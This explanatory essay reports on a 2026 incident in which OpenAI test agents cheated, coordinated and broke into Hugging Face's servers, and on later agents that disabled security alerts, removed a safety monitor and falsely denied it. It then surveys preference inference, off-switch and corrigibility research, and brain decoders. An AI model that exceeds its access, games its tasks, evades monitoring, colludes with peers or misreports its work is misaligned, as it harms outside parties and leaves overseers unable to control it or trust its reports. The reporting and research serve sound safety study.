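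According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Some of the agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. Many of them had tasks that were probably impossible to solve in the intended way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents had already obtained their flag by cheating, but they believed that OpenAI's scoring program would also check how they had found it. They hoped that data at Hugging Face would help them fool this check. The program did not check this,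 so the attack did not improve their scores.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They drew on about 1,300 transcripts, which include each agent's *chain of thought*, the text a model generates as it works through a problem.

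Loosemore was right that capable systems would know what their makers intended. In the transcripts that investigators checked for this, agents often wrote that their actions were not part of the task, and none concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of it. But knowing this rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents using the message board during the attack, more than 90% joined in. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

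A few did hold back. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete any servers, because of the ethical risk.

Other agents did stop and check, as Loosemore predicted, but with one another. One agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea after another replied that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). In a case OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization.

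Wijk and colleagues found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none actually did. Some wrote that it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one.

This looks a lot like Bensinger's genie, but not entirely. A genie that cared only about its own score would not have let ethics stop it from sending an email. It also would not have volunteered for experiments likely to ruin its own chances to get information for others, as a number of these agents did. One agent had most of its budget left when others persuaded it to end its run early for the good of the group.

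The behavior is closer to Loosemore's picture of many weak constraints. The agents had doubts about ethics, but an impossible task and the influence of hundreds of busy peers usually outweighed them. Loosemore expected that considering more context would make a machine more sensible, but here the context included other agents who were already breaking the rules. He could reply that these agents were far from the superintelligence in his argument, though they were capable enough to break into a technology company.

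### Bad test or bad training

Kaplan told Mounk that the incident was a total failure of the test environment and that "incompetence and negligence" came to mind. OpenAI had switched off its usual safety controls, which he considers reasonable in a test, but then failed to contain the test. He also thinks talk of a thousand conspiring agents is misleading, because OpenAI ran one program many times in parallel.

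Much of OpenAI's own account supports him. A team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not understand what this meant. OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later test, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT.

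His point about the single program is weaker. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, so there were at least two models. More importantly, the agents had different tasks, divided up the work and built on each other's discoveries, which made them more dangerous whether or not anyone calls it collaboration. Poor containment explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why they kept going after writing that they shouldn't.

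In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, looks to how companies train these models for an explanation. He uses words such as "seek" and "try" as shorthand, as people do when they say that a plant seeks sunlight. He makes no claim about consciousness or human-like intent, so Kaplan's complaint about humanlike language doesn't apply to his argument.

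A model first learns to imitate human writing, and it picks up patterns that reflect the writers' goals. Then, in reinforcement learning, developers reward it for reasoning its way to correct answers, completing tasks with software, and giving answers that human raters (or AI systems that predict the raters' judgments) approve of. Rewarding approved answers also encourages flattery, since raters often favor answers that tell them what they want to hear.

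After training, the model behaves as if rewards were still coming. It has also learned to find intermediate steps that help with almost any task, such as staying in operation or gaining more control. Cooperation can be one of these steps when several agents have overlapping goals. Bengio expects such behavior to become more serious as models grow more capable, unless developers train them differently. He has proposed a predictor without goals as an alternative.

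OpenAI's data fit this explanation reasonably well. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of the system, and training then reinforced that behavior. Unauthorized communication between agents also became more common. OpenAI thinks this developed from training in which agents were allowed to work together. The company is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

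Both explanations can be true, because training can make a behavior likely while instructions and monitoring can determine how often it appears and how much harm it does. Wijk and colleagues could not settle how training had produced the behavior, because the question was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* (2026) notes that OpenAI set the terms and limited the investigation to the period around the attack.

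### Instructions that agents read as permission

Some smaller incidents resemble the dopamine drip more closely, because the agents followed one instruction at the expense of what people obviously wanted. In a case OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, a user told a long-running research model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way around its access restrictions and then submitted the results on GitHub.

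*V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* points out that OpenAI's published rules for its models already covered this. Under these rules, a user's explicit instruction outranks one that the model finds inside a task, and a model in doubt should ask before doing anything costly or irreversible. Loosemore thought an intelligent machine would work out such a rule for itself, but this model already had the rule and didn't follow it.

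OpenAI says in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it paused access to the model and restored it with closer monitoring. One of its remedies was to train the model to remember instructions better. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that forgetting was the problem and calls the model's behavior "the stuff of The Genie Knows, But Doesn't Care".

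Two cases in October involved newer models. On October 3, an agent repairing a testing system turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages while searching the company's Slack history as a reason to do this. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that another agent, while moving a program to a new system, had removed the program's safety monitor to match a reference version. That agent then told its user that it had not removed the monitor, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

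Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI did not rate either case among its most severe, but said it had no satisfying explanation. According to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company was still trying to work out whether the models were overzealous in following instructions or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring.

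If the agents were overzealous, they made the kind of mistake that Loosemore thought a highly intelligent system would avoid, and clearer instructions might prevent it. But if they tend to evade monitoring, they may be looking for excuses to do so, and a clearer instruction would only make them search harder for one. The false denial doesn't settle which explanation is right, since the agent could have misreported its own work by mistake. OpenAI is developing tests to distinguish overzealousness from a tendency to evade monitoring.

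Good results on such tests may not be conclusive either, because good behavior in a test can have more than one explanation, as with Sotala's charming acquaintance. The agent that removed the monitor ran on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that this model received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But the newsletter Transformer reports that Astra is remarkably aware of when someone is testing it, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra behaved just as worryingly as earlier models in a setting like those behind the summer's incidents.

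It is also hard to say how common such incidents are. METR's study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026). These cases show that the problem isn't confined to one company, but nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents completed.

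### From agents to tools

All of these incidents involved agents, so they don't show that tools break into other companies' computers. If anything, they support Karnofsky's case for keeping a person between a plan and its execution.

They are more informative about the answers a tool gives when it runs on the same kind of model. A chatbot with no access to anything could still have flattered a user or written the sentence telling a user that the monitor was still in place.

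The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is an example of people struggling to check a model's advice. Wijk and colleagues had far more material than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyze it. The model produced well over a thousand pages. The three investigators decided what to believe and publish, much as the user of a tool would, but they often had to trust the model's claims without checking them. It made errors that they missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They noticed no deliberate deception but weren't confident that they would have caught it.

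The evidence applies much less to narrow systems. AlphaFold has no concept of what its makers want, so it cannot knowingly respect or ignore their wishes. It will predict the shape of a toxin as readily as the shape of an enzyme, and any caution has to come from the people who build it, control access to it or use its results.

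## How a machine can infer what people want from their words and choices

Karnofsky's short program from 2012 relied on a function called `work_out_what_the_user_wants`, and Yudkowsky objected that nobody knew how to write it. Researchers have pursued two main approaches. One is to observe people's choices and calculate which preferences would explain them. The other is to train a model on text, since people often write about what they and others want. Neither approach guarantees that a machine will act on what it learns, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. But even a perfectly obedient tool gives bad advice if it is wrong about what its user wants.

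### Working backward from choices

In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply a *reward*, a number that scores outcomes, and the program learns which actions earn the most reward. Outcomes are easy to score in chess, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but much harder to score for a task like cleaning a table. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the program instead observes someone's actions and estimates the reward that the person was pursuing.

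Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists independently developed mathematics very similar to that of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people value from their choices. Knowing what people value makes it possible to predict what they will do in circumstances nobody has observed. Denmark, for example, has taxed new cars heavily for so long that its records contain little evidence of what a tax cut would do, so economists estimated what Danish car buyers value and then simulated lower taxes.

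The largest published use that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool. A model with 360 million parameters (adjustable numbers) learned from 110 million trips how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

People don't always pick what they like best, so the program also needs a rule for how often they slip. The usual assumption is that

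probability of choosing an option ∝ exp(β × reward of the option),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person almost always chooses the best.

Suppose a commuter can take the highway, which is quick, or the coast road, which is pretty. If she cares about speed, the highway is worth 1 to her and the coast road 0. If she cares about scenery, the values are reversed. With β = 1, a commuter who cares about speed takes the highway with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 2.72/3.72, or about 73%. One who cares about scenery takes it 27% of the time.

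The program starts with even odds that she cares about speed. Each highway trip multiplies those odds by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, so the program's estimate rises from 50% to 73% after one trip, 88% after two and 95% after three. If she takes the coast road on the fourth day, the estimate falls back to 88%. With β = 3, a single highway trip would have raised the estimate to 95%.

The program can't work out β from the choices alone, because only β multiplied by the reward affects behavior, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. A careful commuter with a mild preference therefore looks the same as a careless one with a strong preference. When researchers have to guess β, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that it is safer to guess slightly too low than too high. With a low guess, the program draws weaker conclusions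 from each choice.

Mistakes that follow a pattern make it harder to infer what people want than random ones do. *Human irrationality* (2021) considers a person who plans only a few steps ahead and so settles for a small reward nearby, missing a larger one farther away. A program that treats mistakes as random infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more to this person. In the simulations, using the wrong model of a person's errors harmed inference far more than the errors themselves did.

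### Three explanations for the same behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the problem goes deeper than choosing a good value for β. They divide a person into a reward and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into actions, including all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. If the commuter takes the highway every day, at least three explanations fit:

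| Explanation | Value of highway | Value of coast road | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She reasons perfectly and prefers the highway | 1 | 0 | takes the road worth more |
| She is always mistaken and prefers the coast road | −1 | 0 | takes the road worth less |
| She has no preference and follows a habit | 0 | 0 | takes the highway regardless |

A program that accepted the first explanation would recommend the highway, and one that accepted the second would recommend the coast road. Watching her for longer doesn't show which explanation is right, because it is always possible to construct three explanations of this kind that perfectly fit whatever she does in any situation.

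Scientists often settle such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce the commuter's behavior, and the habit explanation does little else, so it is about as short as possible. Changing a perfect reasoner into a perfectly mistaken one takes only two minus signs. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe human biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd explanations are among the simplest, given a reasonable programming language. They conjecture, with good arguments, that the realistic one is longer.

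To break the tie, the program needs *normative assumptions*, which are judgments about what people are likely to want and what counts as sensible behavior. One is the exponential rule, which assumes that people more often choose what is better for them. This is reasonable for a commuter who drives the same roads every day and notices when she is late, but it is a poor assumption about a smoker who keeps trying to quit, because the program would infer that the smoker wants to smoke.

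An assumption like this doesn't have to be exactly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) found reasonable conditions under which the error in the estimated reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model of the person. However, they also proved that small, carefully chosen errors in the model can produce arbitrarily large errors in the reward.

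Another option is to learn people's biases from data. In the simulations in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), this worked better than assuming that people reason perfectly or that they make random mistakes. It still requires a starting point, such as tasks where we already know what the person wants, or an assumption that people are roughly rational.

A third option is to look at how the person reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were even stronger, and she matches his bet. She may want the money and have calculated that she will probably win, or she may be attracted to Bob, believe he has the better hand because he seems confident, and want to flatter him by losing. If Alice were a program, anyone could read the code and see whether it calculated the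 odds or studied Bob. For a human Alice, someone would first have to work out what her brain signals mean, which is the problem brain decoders address.

People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share many of these assumptions. A machine with the same assumptions would judge people's motives correctly about as often as other people do.

### Machines with a reason to ask

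A machine that is unsure what someone wants can ask. In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which helped introduce the idea, points out that this gives the person a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn, without anyone programming in those incentives.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when such a machine would let a person stop it. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. Suppose an assistant program is deciding whether to delete a folder of old files. It estimates a 60% chance that deleting them would help the owner (a value of 10) and a 40% chance that the owner still needs them (a value of −10). Deleting them immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 =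 2. If the program asks first and the owner always answers correctly, it deletes the files only when it should, so the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Now suppose the owner gives the wrong answer one time in ten. Asking is then worth 5, still more than the 2 from deleting the files right away. But if the program is 95% sure that the owner doesn't need the files, deleting them is worth 9 and asking is worth only 8.5, so it deletes them without asking. With these numbers, the program stops asking once it is more than 90% sure, because it then estimates that it is more reliable than the owner.

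Sometimes a machine is right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But resisting shutdown is dangerous when the machine is confident and wrong about what people want. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed cases in which a programmer's mistake in describing the possible rewards leaves the machine with no reason to obey a shutdown command. Carey recommends looking for designs that would still shut down as long as one small, carefully checked component worked.

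Critics add that a very capable machine would predict that it will become confident about what people want. If it expects to learn everything it needs by watching people, it has little reason to accept a shutdown now, since it could later do the job better than they could. Defenders reply that a machine that had really learned what people want would no longer need correcting. That is true, but safety then depends entirely on how the machine learns. If its initial assumptions about people are wrong, more observation may only make it more confident in the wrong answer.

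There may also be no right answer for the machine to find. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that some human values may not fit on a single scale, whereas an assistance game assumes that they do and that the machine is uncertain about which scale a person has.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a small example of a person who can't correct a machine in time. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the robot has to infer which of two shapes the person wants. At one point, the shape she wants requires a block at the side, while the other shape allows a block at the side or on top. If the robot gave the wrong shape a probability of 80% before she places a block at the side, it still gives that shape a probability of at least 67% afterward, and it finishes the wrong shape.

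The robot can solve this problem by assuming that the person chose her move partly to inform it. If she wanted the other shape, she could have shown this by building upward, so a block at the side is strong evidence that she doesn't. This works in a single step, but only in tasks where each goal has a move that can signal it.

For years, researchers tested assistance games only on toy problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. The player sees the plan of a house, and the assistant has to infer the plan from what the player builds and breaks. If the assistant makes a wall too high and the player removes one of the extra blocks, the assistant removes the other extra blocks.

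Human players rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. They rated a human expert at 4.0 and an assistant that had learned by imitating an expert helper at 1.7. The assistant's success depended on a realistic model of its users. Models predicted real players' moves badly when they assumed that players build almost perfectly, and the best model combined planning with imitation of recorded games. But a house in Minecraft has an exact plan, so every block is either right or wrong, which isn't true of most things people want.

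### What language models learn from text

Language models can pick up many normative assumptions from text. For example, someone who writes that a friend keeps meaning to quit smoking has already distinguished what the friend wants from what the friend does. The model still has to judge how much to trust such statements, since people lie and misunderstand themselves.

Words can also reveal more than a single choice does. In a flight-booking game from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), a user who asks for "the flight with the most stops" identifies a flight and reveals a preference that will help with later bookings, while a user who just names the airline reveals much less.

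A model trained on a great deal of text about people can still be bad at learning about one particular person. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, had small models recommend one of three flights in each of five rounds. After each round, the model was shown which flight a simulated user preferred. The researchers compared its recommendations with those of an ideal assistant that updates its estimates as in the commuter example. Without special training, the model agreed with the ideal assistant about one time in three, as expected by chance.

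Training on the users' true choices raised agreement to 69%, and training on the ideal assistant's recommendations raised it to 84%, even though those recommendations were sometimes wrong. The recommendations probably worked better because they reflected only what anyone could have known at that point. The simulated users had fixed preferences and normally followed them exactly, so the test avoids the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

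Larger models also have gaps. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024, revised April 2026), Kim, Kovach and colleagues gave GPT-5, Gemini and Claude up to 125 past investment choices by simulated customers and asked for advice on new ones. Advice generally improved with more data, but GPT-5 learned how much risk a customer would accept better than it learned how much the customer dreaded the worse outcome. Gemini did best with customers who dreaded it strongly, and Claude learned the widest range of preferences. A financial adviser running on GPT-5 could therefore suit some clients well but expose others to losses they would hate.

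### Testing whether models track beliefs

To understand a request, a model often has to know what the person believes. Psychologists call the ability to infer what others think and want *theory of mind* and test it in children with short stories. In one version, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A child who understands Bob's mistake says Bob will look in the box. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* reports that language models match adults even on questions about what one person thinks another believes.

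Models may have read many similar stories, though, so a high score could come from recognizing the pattern. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should rule out explanations such as learned associations, as they do when they test animals. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which small changes to the stories made models fail. These failures are also ambiguous, because a model that can reason about beliefs may still fail if it doesn't infer that Bob can see into a transparent bag.

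*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) replaced the stories with a game. Two AI players, each with a profession, must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. One word suits the first player's profession, another the second's, a third loosely fits both, and the last is a common word unrelated to either. If both players know both professions, they should choose the word that fits both. If only the first player knows the other's profession, both should choose the second player's word. If neither knows the other's, they should choose the common word.

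Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded nearly every time in the first two situations but struggled in the third unless instructed to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other 13 models succeeded only 20 to 30 percent of the time in the second situation. However, many of them were small, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the scenarios, which may have given it an advantage.

A model can also give the right answer while misunderstanding what a character believes. In the story about the ball, it might correctly predict that Bob will look in the box but wrongly assume that Bob knows Alice has changed her mind about where it is. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked models to list the relevant beliefs of every character in 895 stories. The best model scored 62% on a measure that penalizes both missing and incorrect beliefs. When models only had to classify beliefs that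 were already listed, the best scored 86%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the answer key after Bawatneh and colleagues had checked its work on 21 other stories, so some of the answers counted as errors may be disagreements between two models.

### When agents ask about unclear requests

AI agents differ widely in how often they ask users for missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each, on tasks with missing information and a way to question the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two did ask, their first question came, on average, about halfway through the work, by which time an agent may have done a lot based on a wrong assumption.

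A higher rate isn't necessarily better, and the tests don't reliably distinguish useful questions from annoying ones. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) creates unclear requests by deleting details, such as "black" and "leather" from a shopping request. An agent gets credit for asking whenever details are missing. But a shopper who leaves out the color may not care about it, and a machine in an assistance game would ask only if the answer was likely to matter.

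How often an agent asks questions also depends on its scaffold. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested different models in different scaffolds on six unclear versions of each of 48 tasks. The rate of questions varied more between scaffolds than between models. A company may therefore be able to make its agent check with people more often by changing the scaffold instead of retraining the model. It would have to test each combination of model and scaffold, though, because the same change of scaffold made some models more successful at the tasks and others less.

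## How brain decoders learn to read language from neural signals

A stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, can leave people fully aware but unable to speak or type. *Brain decoders*, models that turn recordings of brain activity into words or descriptions, could let some of these people communicate again and tell an assistant what they want.

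A brain decoder is a narrow system that usually works as a tool. Even good decoders get many words wrong, but they are superhuman because no human can read any words from the raw signals. A grandmaster can form an opinion about a chess program's move, but a neuroscientist looking at a decoder's input can't come up with a sentence to compare with its output.

### What scanners and electrodes pick up

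Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of brain cells. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the faint magnetic fields that currents in the brain produce, and electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. Surgeons can also implant tiny electrodes in the brain, where they record nearby cells firing. A survey of the field by Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, gives settings from typical studies:

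| Method | How often it records | Where it records |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI | one image every 2 seconds | much of the brain, in cubes 2.6 mm wide |
| MEG | 1,000 times a second | 208 sensors around the head |
| EEG | 1,024 times a second | 128 electrodes on the scalp |
| Implanted microelectrodes | 30,000 times a second | 256 electrodes in one area that controls speech |

fMRI is slow because blood takes several seconds to respond. People say two or three words a second, so each image mixes the effects of many words. MEG and EEG keep up with speech, but fields from different parts of the brain overlap by the time they reach the sensors, so it is hard to tell where a signal came from. Implants are precise in space and time, but they cover only a small area and require brain surgery.

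MEG usually gives clearer results than EEG. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) tested one method on 723 people who read or listened to a total of five million words. Their model decoded words better from MEG than from EEG, and better from reading than from listening. But an MEG scanner is normally housed in a magnetically shielded room, while some EEG headsets are cheap enough to sell to consumers.

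### From a signal to a sentence

To build a decoder, researchers first record people's brain activity while they hear, type or try to say known words. They then train a model to link the recordings to the words. Some models predict letters or speech sounds from the brain signal. Others predict the brain activity a given sentence should produce, so that a program can compare the prediction with the recording.

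The signal alone rarely settles which words are right, so most decoders add a language model, which estimates how likely a sentence is as ordinary text. A common way to combine the two is to give each candidate sentence the score

log P(signal | sentence) + log P(sentence).

The first term measures how well the recording fits the sentence, and the second measures how plausible the sentence is without the recording. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

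Suppose a woman who can't speak tries to say "I want no water." The decoder can identify every word except the third, which could be "no" or "more". The recording fits "no" three times better, but the language model assigns "more" thirty times the probability of "no".

| Third word | Fit to the signal | Likelihood as text | Total of the logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | 0.06 (log −2.8) | 0.001 (log −6.9) | −9.7 |
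| more | 0.02 (log −3.9) | 0.03 (log −3.5) | −7.4 |

The decoder prints "I want more water" when she meant "I want no water". It would print "no" only if the signal favored that word by more than thirty to one. If the sensors came loose and recorded only noise, the signal would fit both words equally well, and the decoder would still print a sensible sentence.

In *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that current models for turning EEG into text often produce fluent sentences without any meaningful signal. Yang and colleagues describe an audit in which three such models scored about as well on noise as on recordings of people reading. Some tests hide the problem by giving the model the correct previous words at every step, even after it has made a mistake.

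*Brain-CLIPLM* starts from the premise that EEG carries too little information for a whole sentence. It recovers a few cues about the meaning from the signal and uses a language model to write a sentence around them. This is sensible engineering, but someone who sees only the finished sentence can't tell which parts came from the brain.

The last step is to search for the sentence with the best score. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^40 possible ten-word sequences, far too many to check. A *beam search* builds the sentence one word at a time and keeps only the best partial sentences, perhaps 100, at each step. This reduces the number to score to about nine million partial sentences, but the search can discard the right sentence early if its opening is unusual.

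Researchers usually measure the result by its *word error rate*,

(S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words the decoder replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the length of the correct sentence. Printing "more" for "no" is one error in four words, or 25%, even though it reverses the request. A good paraphrase can score close to 100%, so the measure says little about whether the meaning survived.

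### Heard stories and remembered videos

In May 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published a decoder that produced continuous text from fMRI recordings. Each participant had listened to about 16 hours of stories in the scanner. For a new story, a language model proposed continuations of the text, a second model predicted the brain activity each would cause, and the program kept the continuations whose predicted activity best matched the recording.

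The decoder built by Tang's team had a word error rate of 92 to 94%. The researcher Andy Matuschak calls this figure misleading, because the decoder was meant to capture the gist. In one passage, it kept the narrator's words "leave me alone" but attributed them to another character. According to Yang and colleagues, people who read only the decoded text could answer questions about the story. When Tang's team replaced the brain-based scores with random ones, accuracy fell to chance, so the accuracy didn't come from the language model alone.

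The decoder also recovered some of the meaning of stories that participants told themselves silently and of silent films they watched. The film results raised the possibility of decoding thoughts that people haven't put into words.

In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) had six Japanese volunteers watch short videos in an fMRI scanner and later recall them. Other people had written 20 captions for each video, and a language model converted the captions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A simple linear model then learned to predict these numbers from brain activity. To describe a new video, the program started from a meaningless placeholder and added and replaced words over 100 rounds, keeping the versions whose numbers were closest to those predicted from brain activity.

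The descriptions were good enough to pick the right video out of 100 about half the time, compared with 1% for guessing. For recalled videos, the best participants reached almost 40%. The method worked nearly as well when Horikawa ignored the brain's language areas, and it produced English even though the volunteers were native Japanese speakers. Shuffling the words of a description made it fit the brain data less well, which suggests that the signals carried some information about who did what to whom.

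Written prompts told the volunteers which previously seen videos to recall, and the main results averaged five recordings for each video. Horikawa doesn't know whether the method would correctly describe an unusual scene, such as a man biting a dog, because the captions and the language models are both biased toward ordinary events. He describes the output as an interpretation that depends on the choice of captions and models, not a direct readout of what is in someone's mind.

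### Typed sentences

Meta's Brain2Qwerty v2 decodes typed sentences from brain recordings. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) used MEG to record nine volunteers for ten hours each while they typed 22,000 sentences in total. The volunteers were healthy, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. They heard each sentence, paused, and typed it without seeing the text on a screen. Most of the useful signal came from the part of the brain that controls finger movement.

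The previous version, described in *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), needed to know exactly when a person pressed each key. The new version works that out for itself. *Text Without Typing* explains its three stages. An encoder turns the signal into characters, an aligner groups them into words and estimates each word's meaning, and a language model, Qwen3, writes the final sentence. The Decoder reports how the results compare with two simpler versions, one of which corrects letters using statistics about common letter sequences:

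| Version | Wrong words | Wrong characters |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 55% | 28% |
| Encoder with letter statistics | 43% | 26% |
| Full system with Qwen3 | 39% | 31% |

Qwen3 got more words right but more characters wrong, because it writes a fluent sentence even when the signal doesn't support one. For the participant with the worst results, "cars are not allowed on this road" became "had she not fallen down the stairs". Only "not" is right, so the word error rate is 6/7, or 86%, but nothing about the sentence looks wrong. The version with letter statistics often produces strings that aren't words, which makes it less useful for conversation but lets a reader see that something has failed.

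For the best participant, the word error rate was 22%, and about half the sentences had at most one wrong word. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) compares the system's average accuracy of 61% with 8% for other non-invasive methods. The 8% figure corresponds to the error rate of Tang's fMRI decoder. If it comes from that decoder, the comparison overstates Meta's advantage, because recovering the gist of a story someone hears is a different task from recovering the keys someone presses.

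Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling improves it by roughly the same amount. *Text Without Typing* reports that the encoder got about 50% of characters wrong after 20 hours of recordings and about 25% after 90. The data doubled a little over twice, and each doubling cut the error rate by about 12 percentage points. The trend must flatten eventually, since errors can't fall below zero, but the data showed no sign of this yet.

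Fake signals help check whether a decoder really reads the brain. Some word decoders did well on fake signals because the timing of the recording windows revealed information about the words. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) reports that the earlier Brain2Qwerty passed this check. Its character accuracy fell from 35% to 7% with fake signals, close to the 3% expected from guessing.

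Meta says the new system can decode in real time, but The Decoder says it can't yet. It is also far less accurate than implants, which can decode typing with fewer than 2% of words wrong. Because the system was trained on real finger movements, nobody yet knows how well it would work for someone who can't move.

### Words that people only imagine saying

The best speech decoders use implants in people who try to speak. Yang and colleagues describe a man with ALS whose decoder got 9.8% of words wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary, after about two hours of training data. But trying to speak is tiring for people with severe paralysis, who might prefer to say the words silently to themselves.

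In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied imagined speech in four people with electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Three had ALS and one had had a stroke. Imagined words produced much the same patterns as words they tried to say, but weaker. A separate signal showed whether the person meant to move, even in a man who could move only his eyes.

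Three of the four participants then imagined speaking sentences shown on a screen, while a decoder turned their brain activity into text in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. With 125,000 words, which two of them tried, the rates ranged from 26% to 54%. The decoders had learned from up to an hour of imagined speech, as well as earlier recordings of attempted speech.

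Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that participants hadn't been asked to produce. In one test, a woman with ALS memorized three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. A decoder could partly identify which arrows she had memorized, probably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. It failed when she memorized only one arrow or a drawing made of three lines, although the hand movements were similar. The signal became stronger when she deliberately memorized the arrows as words instead of pictures.

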